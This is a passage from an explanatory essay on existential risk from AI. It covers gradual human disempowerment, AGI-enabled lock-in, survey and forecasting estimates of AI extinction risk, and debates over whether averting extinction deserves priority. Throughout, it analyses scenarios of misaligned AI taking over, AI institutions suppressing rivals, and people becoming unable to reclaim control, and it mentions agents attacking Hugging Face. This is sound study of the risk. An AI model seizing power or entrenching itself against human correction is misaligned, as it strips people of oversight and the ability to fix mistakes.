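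States then depend less on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and have less need to listen to the people they govern. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies could be in the same position. Automated police would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and better surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it began.

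AI could also remove a cultural safeguard against harmful ideologies. Ideologies that ruined their followers have usually died out with them or lost ground to less harmful rivals. If AI systems could spread such an ideology among themselves, it could survive even after destroying its human followers.

People might try to use one part of society to repair another, for example by having the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens who once funded the government would then depend on it for money, so it would have more power over them and less reason to listen to them. Companies that had grown rich from AI could also spend money to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. In the end, people might still vote, while the politicians they elected relied on AI to draft, explain and carry out the laws.

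Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to obtain necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and materials. Absolute disempowerment could lead to extinction if people could no longer afford to live, while relative disempowerment would need further steps to do so.

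This is a chain of plausible incentives, but nobody has observed the whole chain. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to judge how much societies' dependence on people protects human interests, because every society so far has depended on them.

### Could institutions take authority back?

People can often reverse a decision to delegate, so Sienicki and Sienicki do not count delegation as disempowerment while people can still overrule or replace the AI system and have institutions able to change the arrangement. Suppose a city hands its water supply to an AI system and dismisses its engineers. After twenty years nobody in the city can run the pumps, but it could still train or hire new engineers within a few years. The loss becomes permanent only if something prevents this. For example, the network may have become too complex for people to run, or those who profit from the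 AI system may be able to block every attempt to replace it.

Jedlička takes the objection further, complaining that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes feedback that worsens the danger but leaves out feedback that would slow it down, especially organised resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers later destroyed threshing machines, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI. Jedlička thinks workers displaced by AI may organise more effectively than earlier ones, since many are highly skilled.

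The historical cases give this objection only partial support. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and mechanisation continued. The screenwriters had leverage because the studios still needed their scripts. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose this kind of leverage, so people who resisted while employers and governments still needed them would have a much better chance of succeeding than people who waited until most of the work was automated.

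Some of the opposition to taking authority back from AI systems would come from people. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" who defend the system because their jobs and incomes depend on AI companies. Others might defend it because they have become attached to AI companions. Anyone who wanted to restore human control might have to win a political struggle against other people before any AI system resisted.

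Differences between countries are a better reason to doubt that the loss would be complete. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, and China's government keeps tighter control over its use. Jedlička therefore thinks AI is unlikely to spread uniformly enough to cause a "global and permanent" loss of influence. But Kulveit and colleagues had already warned that countries that gave up the economic benefits of AI might fall behind, so the strongest economies could be the ones where people had the least influence.

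But a country can fall behind without losing its independence. Many small countries today govern themselves alongside much stronger ones. Whether they could still do so alongside powers run by AI would depend on how much those powers wanted their land and energy, and on whether anything restrained those powers. Kulveit and colleagues believe that people can still prevent gradual disempowerment, so they are describing a point of no return that humanity has not yet reached.

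### Why AI might make an arrangement last

Human regimes have ended because rulers died, officials disobeyed or rivals defeated them. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence would make it possible to build institutions that avoid all three. Artificial general intelligence here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. "Lock-in" means that an important feature of the future that was previously open becomes very hard to change.

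An institution that wanted to last would first have to preserve its aims. People pass on their values imperfectly, and each generation changes them. The institution could instead store an AI system that judged new situations by the original aims, keep copies in many places, and use digital error correction to repair damaged data. According to the report, errors would be extremely unlikely even over millions of years.

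The institution would also need its AI systems to keep acting on those aims. A system that learns from experience may come to value different things. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest restarting an unaltered copy for important decisions, or asking many slightly different systems and following the majority. If each of three systems had an independent 1 percent chance of judging wrongly, the chance that at least two did so would be

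3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The majority would be wrong about three times in ten thousand. But copies of one model may share a fault, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face probably did, and voting does not correct an error that most of the copies make.

Finally, the institution would have to keep rivals from becoming strong enough to overthrow it. If it already dominated the world's economy and armed forces, it could build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered everyone else and watch for anyone who tried to make powerful weapons, found a competing power or escape into space. The report concludes that such an institution could last for millions, perhaps trillions, of years, unless it met a stronger alien civilisation or ran out of usable resources.

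Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, give a simpler reason to expect that an AI takeover would be irreversible. They expect AI's abilities to grow much faster than people's, and they put the historical growth of computing power at 20 to 30 percent a year. As a rough illustration, if AI's abilities grew by 25 percent a year and people's by 2 percent, AI's advantage after 50 years would be about 26,000 times as large as at the start. People who were too weak to regain control immediately would have almost no chance by then, unless the AI systems fought one another or chose to give power back.

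### Reasons to doubt that it would be permanent

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mostly argue that lasting institutions are feasible and say little about whether anyone would build one. Their most confident claim about how long such an institution could last assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, thinks lock-in could determine the far future, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* he calls his main treatment of the idea "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* is much more thorough, but it still relies on technology that nobody has built.

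Lasting very long also requires an extremely low rate of failure. To have an even chance of surviving a million years, an institution must have a chance of breaking down in any year below about 1 in 1.4 million. If that chance were 1 in 10,000, the institution would still be far more stable than any government in history, but it would have an even chance of lasting only about 7,000 years. That is longer than recorded history but short compared with the future humanity might have. No present evidence about AI can distinguish these two rates.

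The lock-in argument also assumes that someone has learned how to give AI systems lasting aims, so it supports fears of a permanent human dictatorship more than fears of permanent rule by misaligned AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, warn that people who controlled powerful, obedient AI could use it to subjugate everyone else. A misaligned AI that had taken over might be unable to pass on its aims to the systems it built. Its successors might have different aims or fight each other.

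However, instability among AI systems would not necessarily help people. Disempowerment is permanent if no later regime returns power to them, even if a thousand regimes replace one another. Suppose each regime lasts 1,000 years and has an independent 1 percent chance of restoring human influence. Over a million years, the chance that none of them does so is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

On these assumptions, people would almost certainly regain influence, provided they were still alive and able to use it. But if no AI system had any reason to share power with people, their chance of regaining influence would be zero at every change of regime. Evidence that AI regimes would be unstable is therefore not enough to show that people would recover. Recovery also depends on whether some of those regimes would need human allies or care what people wanted.

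Permanence is also hard to establish for gradual disempowerment, because it might leave many AI-run companies and states competing, with no dominant institution to maintain it. Growiec and Prettner expect one AI to dominate eventually, since it could run copies of itself on all available hardware and small advantages would grow. They add that a long balance of power among several AIs would also be bad for people. This is plausible if the AIs compete for resources that people need. It is less clear that people would never get a chance to regain power, since rivals in human politics often seek the support of weaker groups.

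### Is it a catastrophe if people live well?

Permanent disempowerment is an existential catastrophe only if the loss is also large. Its size depends partly on what people lose. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes three losses. In domination, AI systems exercise illegitimate power over people. In incapacitation, people lose the ability to build good lives, which includes finding food and shelter, forming relationships and doing things they find meaningful. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

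If people lived comfortably but had no influence, they would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated. AI systems would also dominate them if the systems' power was illegitimate. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players consent, and the coach uses this power to help them, so it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them. People might similarly agree to let wise AI systems govern. But people who were permanently disempowered could not take back their consent, whereas a player can leave the team or ask for a new coach.

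Bales mostly sets aside how bad each loss would be, and suggests that some disempowerment might even be desirable. A cruel dictator's loss of control is very different from the loss of democratic control. He also concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI systems, and he considers the case for expecting such systems speculative. Milder forms would require less powerful systems, but it is harder to show that these forms would be catastrophic.

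Even if people lived comfortably, a permanently disempowered humanity could not correct the mistakes of its own time, including ones that nobody had yet recognised. People have collectively corrected some terrible mistakes. If the powers of 1700 had been able to make their institutions permanent, slavery might never have ended. One reason to think the comfortable case is not a catastrophe is that most people already have almost no influence over the direction of civilisation and can still have good lives. Many might hardly notice if the remaining influence passed from human governments to AI systems, but they would still lose the collective ability to correct mistakes.

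People's comfort would also depend on the AI systems remaining well disposed towards them. Bales notes that disenfranchisement could make extinction more likely, because many decisions are now made by people who care whether humanity survives. People without influence could do little if their land became more valuable for something else or if the systems' aims changed.

Whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on how much someone values the scale of the future. Greaves's test compares an event with immediate extinction, so let the expected value of the future be 100 as things stand and 0 after extinction. Suppose people keep the Earth and live well, while AI systems use the rest of the reachable universe for nothing of value. Someone who thinks the universe could otherwise have held vast numbers of good lives might give this future a value of 1. The loss would be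 99 percent, well above both thresholds Greaves suggests. Someone who cares mainly that humanity survives and flourishes might give it a value of 70, a loss of 30 percent, which is below both thresholds. These two people could agree about everything that would happen and still disagree about whether it was an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith answers this question with a single number, the 95 percent probability he assigns to his final premise, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. The remaining 5 percent covers every future in which AI systems take control and things still go well enough. A reader who accepted all his predictions about AI but lowered the 95 percent to 50 percent would reduce Carlsmith's overall estimate from about 5 percent to 2.7 percent.

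### What if AI successors have good lives?

The loss could also be smaller if AI systems had lives worth living. Kasirzadeh defines existential risk by what happens to humanity, and notes that Bostrom's definition covers "Earth-originating intelligent life". She says she is following the usual focus of the debate and does not mean that other sentient beings matter less. A future in which flourishing AI minds had permanently displaced people would be an existential catastrophe on her definition, but might not be on Bostrom's.

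AI successors could make up for what humanity lost only if they could have experiences, or have well-being in some other way, and if their lives went well. Intelligence doesn't guarantee either condition. Bostrom describes a wealthy world of unconscious machines with nobody in it to benefit, and those machines would meet neither condition.

Competition among AI systems could produce such a world, because the most productive systems would spread whether or not they felt anything. But Kulveit and colleagues also observe that natural selection, which selects only for reproduction, still produced animals that enjoy eating and company, because these pleasures help them survive. Competition among AI systems might likewise produce good experiences as a by-product. Nobody knows whether it would, because nobody knows whether a machine can have experiences.

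Uncertainty about this can decide whether a takeover counts as existential. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30 percent chance that AI successors could have well-being and, if they could, a 50 percent chance that their future would be as good as the one humanity expected. If every other outcome is worth nothing, the expected value is

0.30 × 0.50 × 100 = 15

The takeover would destroy 85 percent of the expected value. This would be an existential catastrophe at a threshold of 50 percent, but not at 90 percent. The calculation leaves out the possibility that AI successors would suffer. If enough of them did, the future could be worse than one with nobody in it.

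A good future for AI would not excuse a takeover that brought it about. If one people conquers another and the conquerors' descendants live happily, the conquest was still a grave wrong to those who lost their country. Someone might therefore oppose an AI takeover because of what it would do to people, yet deny that it would be an existential catastrophe.

### Existential risk without extinction

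If no AI could ever find and kill the last survivors, the argument for extinction would fail, but AI could still pose an existential risk, because people might live on without ever regaining control. Someone arguing for this risk would have to show that people would never regain control and that the resulting future would be far worse than the one they had lost. They would not need to explain how an AI could reach everyone or why it would want them all dead.

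Reasons to expect an AI takeover do not by themselves show that people could never regain control, or that those living under AI rule would have lost most of what the future could have held. Dung argues in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. His main premises are that people will be able to build AI capable of this, that they will build it, that some of it will be misaligned, and that the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity. These premises support the prediction that people will lose control, but the other two claims need further reasons.

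Greenblatt estimates that a quarter of AI takeovers would kill everyone, so 75 out of 100 would leave people alive. How much these 75 add to existential risk depends on the two claims. Suppose, with invented figures, that people never regained control in 60 percent of them, or 45 cases, and that two thirds of the 45 destroyed most of the future's value. That would be 30 existential catastrophes with survivors. If all 25 extinctions also counted as existential catastrophes, the total would be 55, and more than half would have survivors. But if people failed to regain control in only 10 percent of the 75 cases, and the two-thirds share stayed the same, only 5 catastrophes would have survivors, and extinction would account for most of the risk.

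## What do published probabilities of AI extinction measure?

Many figures quoted as the chance of human extinction from AI also cover futures in which people survive, and others are for much smaller disasters. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* also reports a 10 percent estimate from more than 270 experts whom the MIT AI Risk Initiative consulted. Their estimate was for AI causing more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years, without further safeguards. A million deaths would be one person in 8,000 worldwide, and $100 billion is less than Hurricane Katrina cost.

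### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, and its results are among the most widely quoted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in autumn 2023. AI Impacts asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment includes futures in which people all survive but have no control. A researcher who answered 10 percent might have meant 9 percent for extinction and 1 percent for disempowerment, or the reverse.

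AI Impacts worded the question in three ways and gave each researcher only one version.

| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | none | 5% | 16.2% |
| "future AI advances" | next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to these outcomes, so the question about control describes a narrower event than the first question. Its answers should have been lower, but they were higher, as they were in 2022. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the two means in 2023 differ by about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference. Perhaps people found the outcome easier to imagine when the question named a mechanism.

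In a separate question, researchers had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then divide 100 percent among outcomes ranging from good to bad. On average they gave 9 percent to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. That category is at least as broad as the one in the first question, and the researchers no longer had to allow for such machines never existing. Both differences should have raised the answer, but it was little more than half as high as the answer to the first question. Assigning probabilities to the good outcomes as well may have made people take them more seriously.

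Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed nearly a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that AI Impacts promotes the idea of an existential threat by the way it asks about extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. The answers are unstable because they depend on wording, but they are not necessarily too high, since another wording might have raised them.

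AI Impacts published its fourth survey, conducted in December 2024, in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median answer to the first question doubled from 5 to 10 percent. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5 to 10. Across the three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers gave a probability of at least 10 percent, so slightly more answers below 10 percent would have brought the median below 10.

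Only about a tenth of the 19,874 people invited replied, and 1,580 remained in the analysis. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less in the conferences and journals it used to find participants. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may also attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Nobody knows the net effect on the answers about extinction.

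Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people at an event at Harvard an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend, but the paper also attributes the gap to changes in the wording and answer format, and to more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

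An average also hides how much the researchers disagree. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that in the December 2024 survey, a quarter of the researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 25 percent or more.

### Catastrophe and extinction in the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament, held from June to October 2022, in which forecasters were asked about catastrophe and extinction separately. The forecasters were experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The institute defined an AI catastrophe as one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. A fall to 4,000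 people would therefore count as extinction, though Vermeer, of the RAND study, thinks a few thousand survivors could revive the species.

The table gives the median forecasts of the AI experts and the superforecasters. The last column is the chance of extinction divided by the chance of catastrophe.

| Forecasters and date | AI catastrophe | Extinction from AI | Implied chance of extinction, given a catastrophe |
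|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, by 2050 | 5% | 1.1% | 22% |
| AI experts, by 2100 | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Superforecasters, by 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 4% |
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |

An argument from AI catastrophe to extinction needs an estimate of the chance of extinction given a catastrophe, like those in the last column. For 2100, the experts' medians imply that three in four AI catastrophes would leave at least 5,000 people alive. The experts' figure for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', but their implied chances of extinction given a catastrophe were much closer, at 25 and 18 percent. The two groups therefore seem to disagree about extinction by 2100 mostly because they disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

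Dividing medians is only a rough guide, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 5, 12 and 30 percent, and the chance of extinction at 4, 0.1 and 3 percent, in the same order. Dividing the median for extinction (3 percent) by the median for catastrophe (12 percent) suggests that a quarter of catastrophes end in extinction. But the forecasters' own ratios are 80 percent, just under 1 percent and 10 percent, none of which is close to a quarter. The tournament's samples were also small, with about 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters.

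The experts' 25 percent matches Greenblatt's estimate of the share of AI takeovers that would kill everyone, but neither figure confirms the other because they are shares of different events. An AI could take over without killing a tenth of humanity, and an engineered disease could kill that many people without a takeover.

### The institute's later studies

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put new questions about AI risk to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group it surveys repeatedly. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that the questions covered a catastrophe from any source that killed more than a tenth of humanity, and one of that size directly caused by AI. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek report of a Bloomberg article, gives the experts' median estimates for the AI catastrophe as 0.3 percent by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100,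 and the superforecasters' as 0.1, 0.88 and 2.4 percent. Both groups' estimates roughly doubled when the institute told them to assume rapid AI progress.

The experts' figure for 2100 is less than half the 12 percent from 2022, while the superforecasters' figure has barely changed. The institute asked a different group of experts this time, so the drop doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The new figures also don't include a separate estimate for extinction. If extinction made up the same share of each figure as in 2022, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be about 1.3 percent for the experts and 0.4 percent for the superforecasters, but those shares may have changed.

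The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. The groups were much closer on a broader question, which covered extinction, major falls in population and very low well-being over the next thousand years. The concerned group's median was 40 percent and the sceptics' was 30 percent. Many sceptics therefore saw a substantial risk that AI would eventually cause great harm, but thought an existential catastrophe this century very unlikely.

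### What "P(doom)" leaves out

People in AI often call their personal estimate of a terrible outcome their "P(doom)", but the term specifies neither the outcome nor a date. Christiano avoided the problem in April 2023 by publishing separate estimates:

- He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent.
- He put the chance that most humans would die within ten years of people building powerful AI at 20 percent. By "powerful" he meant able to make human labour obsolete.
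- He put the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within the same ten years at 46 percent.

Christiano's three outcomes overlap. Of the 20 percentage points for most people dying, 11 came from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as a more destructive war during a period of rapid change. His 46 percent figure combined the 22 points for takeover, those 9 points, and 15 for other lasting mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia. News outlets reported the 46 percent as a 50 percent chance of "doom", but none of the three estimates is the probability that every human dies. Christiano also warned that his numbers were imprecise and varied from day to day.

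The same confusion appeared in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The headline refers to extinction, but Christiano was describing a loss of control, which people might survive.

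News reports can just as easily misstate an estimate's time limit. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 percent. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports this correctly in its text, but the summary above the text says "this decade", which leaves only about four years.

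*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Hubinger's estimate beside two others. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50 percent for human extinction, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 percent within three years if governments do not regulate AI and developers do not coordinate a slowdown. If Hubinger's 10 percent risk were spread evenly over a decade, it would come to about 3 percent in the first three years, which is even further from Williams's 70 percent. Some of the gap may come from Williams's condition, because Hubinger stated no such condition and his figure presumably allows for regulation or a slowdown.

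A person can honestly give several values of P(doom) without changing their beliefs, depending on whether "doom" means takeover or extinction and whether the estimate assumes that people build superintelligent AI. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 percent chance that people build it this century, a 30 percent chance that it takes over if they do, and a 25 percent chance that everyone dies if it takes over. The chance of takeover is 30 percent if people build it, and 18 percent overall. The chance of extinction by this route is 7.5 percent if people build it, and 4.5 percent overall.

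Some people also adjust their estimates to account for other people's views. In June 2024 Hinton said his own impression of the risk was above 50 percent, but he would put it at 10 to 20 percent after taking other people's opinions into account. Averaging Hinton's adjusted figure with his colleagues' estimates would count the colleagues' opinions twice.

### Estimates from past events

A forecaster can also start with a reference class, a group of past events similar to the one being forecast, and ask how often those events led to the outcome of interest. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects several such classes for superhuman AI. His estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on which classes he used and how he combined them.

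The highest figures come from cases where a species encountered a more capable one. In one comparison, 67 percent of the large animal species it covers died out soon after humans arrived, though Freitas-Groff's weighted average across all his such comparisons is about 7 percent. The lowest figures come from other suspected threats to humanity, such as asteroids, supernovas and biological weapons, none of which has an estimate above 0.06 percent. He notes that AI may be more dangerous than an accidental threat because it can act on its own aims, but that the danger may also be more speculative.

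Another class consists of inventions that once seemed threatening. None of them has killed everyone, but a record of zero extinctions doesn't prove that the risk is zero. Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical method that starts from an assumption about the risk and revises it in light of the record. If n threatening inventions have caused no extinctions, his starting assumption gives the next one an estimated risk of

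0.5 / (n + 1)

Counting 7 such inventions gives about 6 percent, and counting 81 gives about 0.6 percent. These are close to the highest and lowest figures he reports for this class. The estimate depends heavily on which inventions someone considers threatening. It also depends on the starting assumption, because nobody would be left to record an invention that killed everyone.

Freitas-Groff separately estimated the share of humanity's resources that AI would control at between 5 and 60 percent, with averages of about 16 to 26 percent. His average estimates for extinction were only 0.03 to 4 percent. The estimates differ partly because some of his classes, such as governments and corporations, control a large share of the world's resources while the individuals who live under them survive. He concludes that existential risk, which includes permanent disempowerment, should fall between the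 two ranges.

His figure for control is an expected share of resources, not a probability of takeover. An expected share of 20 percent could mean a one in five chance that AI controls everything, or a certainty that it controls a fifth. The figure also includes AI control that benefits people. Dividing his extinction figure by his control figure would therefore not give the chance that a takeover kills everyone.

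### How much can the numbers tell us about the risk?

Forecasters usually earn trust by making many predictions that other people can check. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* asks who would have been right if AI had not killed everyone by 2100, the superforecasters who gave extinction about a 0.4 percent chance or the experts who gave it 3 percent. Both groups would have expected survival, with probabilities of about 99.6 and 97 percent, so someone who had considered them equally likely to be right would have reason to raise their confidence in the superforecasters only from 50 to 50.7 percent. The superforecasters' success on short-term questions shows that they handle probabilities carefully, but not that their skill extends to an event with no precedent.

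People can also give similar probabilities for different reasons. According to Insider.gr, members of the institute's panel mentioned engineered diseases, autonomous weapons, nuclear escalation and rogue AI as possible causes of a catastrophe. Some of the less worried members thought the most plausible routes involved human decisions, with AI in a supporting role. In the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, researchers judged how likely AI systems in 2043 were to have each of eleven traits. The only trait with a median rating below an even chance was taking actions to gain power, which Carlsmith's argument depends on. Many researchers who gave extinction or disempowerment a 5 or 10 percent chance may therefore have had other routes in mind.

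A forecaster may also give a low probability of extinction because they expect people to respond to the danger. A commenter on Hanania's article suggests that some optimistic forecasters expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. Such a forecaster could agree with a pessimist about how dangerous unrestricted AI would be and disagree only about whether governments will restrict it.

Surveying more people does not remove errors they share, such as a mistake that AI researchers might all have picked up from the same flawed argument. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI and not, as far as they know, in forecasting. They still think the answers are worth using, because researchers know the technology and have watched it develop. Hinton is more doubtful about putting numbers on the risk. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn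 Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he says "Nobody knows how to estimate it", but he still defends 10 percent as reasonable.

These figures are much better evidence of what informed people believe than of what AI will do. They contradict both the claim that only a few eccentrics take the danger seriously and the claim that experts agree extinction is likely. Grace and colleagues infer from the wide spread of answers that there is no strong evidence, understood by all experts, that extinction is certain or implausible.

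Estimates that give a probability for each step are more useful than a single P(doom), because a reader who disagrees with one probability can replace it. A reader might accept the tournament experts' 12 percent chance of an AI catastrophe but think that only one in a hundred of those catastrophes would end in extinction. That reader would put the chance of extinction at 0.12 percent instead of the experts' 3 percent. Carlsmith's product of six probabilities allows the same kind of correction.

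## Does the difference change what should be done?

AI is less likely to kill everyone than to cause a catastrophe that some people survive, so how much extinction should influence decisions depends on how much worse it would be than such a catastrophe. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 percent, though he thought most people believe the opposite.

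With today's population, the war with survivors would kill about 7.9 billion people, and extinction would add only 80 million deaths. But extinction would also prevent everything that might have come later. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and Parfit expected the Earth to stay habitable for at least another billion years.

Parfit expected two groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would count all the happiness that extinction would prevent. Others, who care little about the sum of happiness but value science, art and progress towards a just world, would expect the greatest achievements to lie in the future. Both arguments depend on the survivors of the smaller war recovering, because otherwise most of the difference between the two wars would disappear.

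### Bostrom's case for priority

Bostrom used the number of possible future lives to argue that existential risk should come first. In his 2013 paper he supposed that a billion people could live on the Earth sustainably for another billion years. If each lives for a century, the number of future lives is

10⁹ × 10⁹ / 100 = 10¹⁶

Lowering the chance of losing this future by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would save 100 million lives in expectation. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, the same reduction would save about 80.

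Bostrom concluded from such reasoning that, as a rule of thumb, people acting for the impartial good should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. He called this rule "maxipok". Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects it, even for people who care most about the far future, on the grounds that many other projects would do about as much expected good.

The priority also depends on several ethical assumptions. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead asks whether it matters if people exist in the future, whether each further period of flourishing adds as much value as the last, whether we should discount future benefits, and whether we should accept gambles with a tiny chance of an enormous gain. Beckstead defends the answers that favour Bostrom, but someone who rejects even one may reach a different conclusion.

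Even on Bostrom's assumptions, preventing catastrophes can matter as much as preventing extinction. Suppose a government can fund only one of two programmes (the numbers are invented). A catastrophe programme would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that kills 99 percent of people, and an extinction programme would remove a one in a million chance that everyone dies. If we count only people now alive, the catastrophe programme saves 7.9 million expected lives and the extinction programme saves 8,000. If we add 10¹⁶ future lives, the extinction programme saves about 10 billion and becomes the better choice. But if the survivors of the catastrophe had a 1 in 1,000 chance of never recovering, the catastrophe programme would also remove a one in a million chance of losing the future, and it would save slightly more expected lives than the extinction programme.

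### Thorstad's objection

Bostrom's calculation assumes that humanity would last a billion years if it avoided catastrophe now. The philosopher David Thorstad questions this assumption in *High risk, low reward*. People who worry about existential risk often think the danger this century is very high. He argues that if later centuries are equally dangerous, surviving this one gains humanity only a short future.

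In his simplest model, every century has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is

V = v × (1 − r) / r

At a risk of 20 percent per century, the future is worth four centuries of human life. At 0.1 percent it is worth almost a thousand. Now suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f. The chance of survival rises by f × r, and survival is worth v / r, which includes this century and the expected value of all later ones. The action is therefore worth

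f × r × v / r = f × v

If the risk is constant across centuries, halving it for this century alone is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk started at 20 percent or 2 percent. An action that lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high. With Bostrom's population of a billion and a risk of 20 percent per century, his reduction of 10⁻⁸ would save about 50 expected lives instead of 100 million. Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues more generally that correcting common errors pushes the value of reducing existential risk well below leading estimates.

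The result changes if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils", when they have powerful technology but have not yet learned to control it. The table gives Thorstad's figures for cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth, measured in centuries of human life at today's value.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
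|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Reducing the risk now is extremely valuable only if the risk soon falls very low and stays there. Thorstad finds little reason to expect this. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser and more united, but several countries already contain at least 5 percent of the world's people. Uniting the world would multiply such a country's stake in human survival by at most 20, and the argument needs the risk to fall by a much larger factor. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that can deflect asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect one towards it.

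Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself would end the dangerous period, which is a large omission for arguments about AI. *AGI and Lock-in* contends that AI would make it possible to build institutions that last for millions of years. If so, those institutions might keep other risks low for just as long. AI could then be the greatest danger of the period and also bring it to an end, though people would have to trust such an institution with enormous power.

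Uncertainty about the future also weakens his objection. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, cites Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give a very high or a very low probability to humanity's surviving for a billion years. *Extinction risk and longtermism* also notes that even a constant risk might be far below the 0.1 percent a year that the economist Nicholas Stern assumed. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that the risk will stay at 20 percent per century, but gives a 10 percent chance to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01 percent. The expected value of Thorstad's action is then

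0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 160 ≈ 16 centuries

Nearly all of this comes from the less likely possibility, that the danger will pass. Thorstad can ask what justifies giving that possibility a 10 percent chance, but his opponents need only a modest one.

### If possible people count for less

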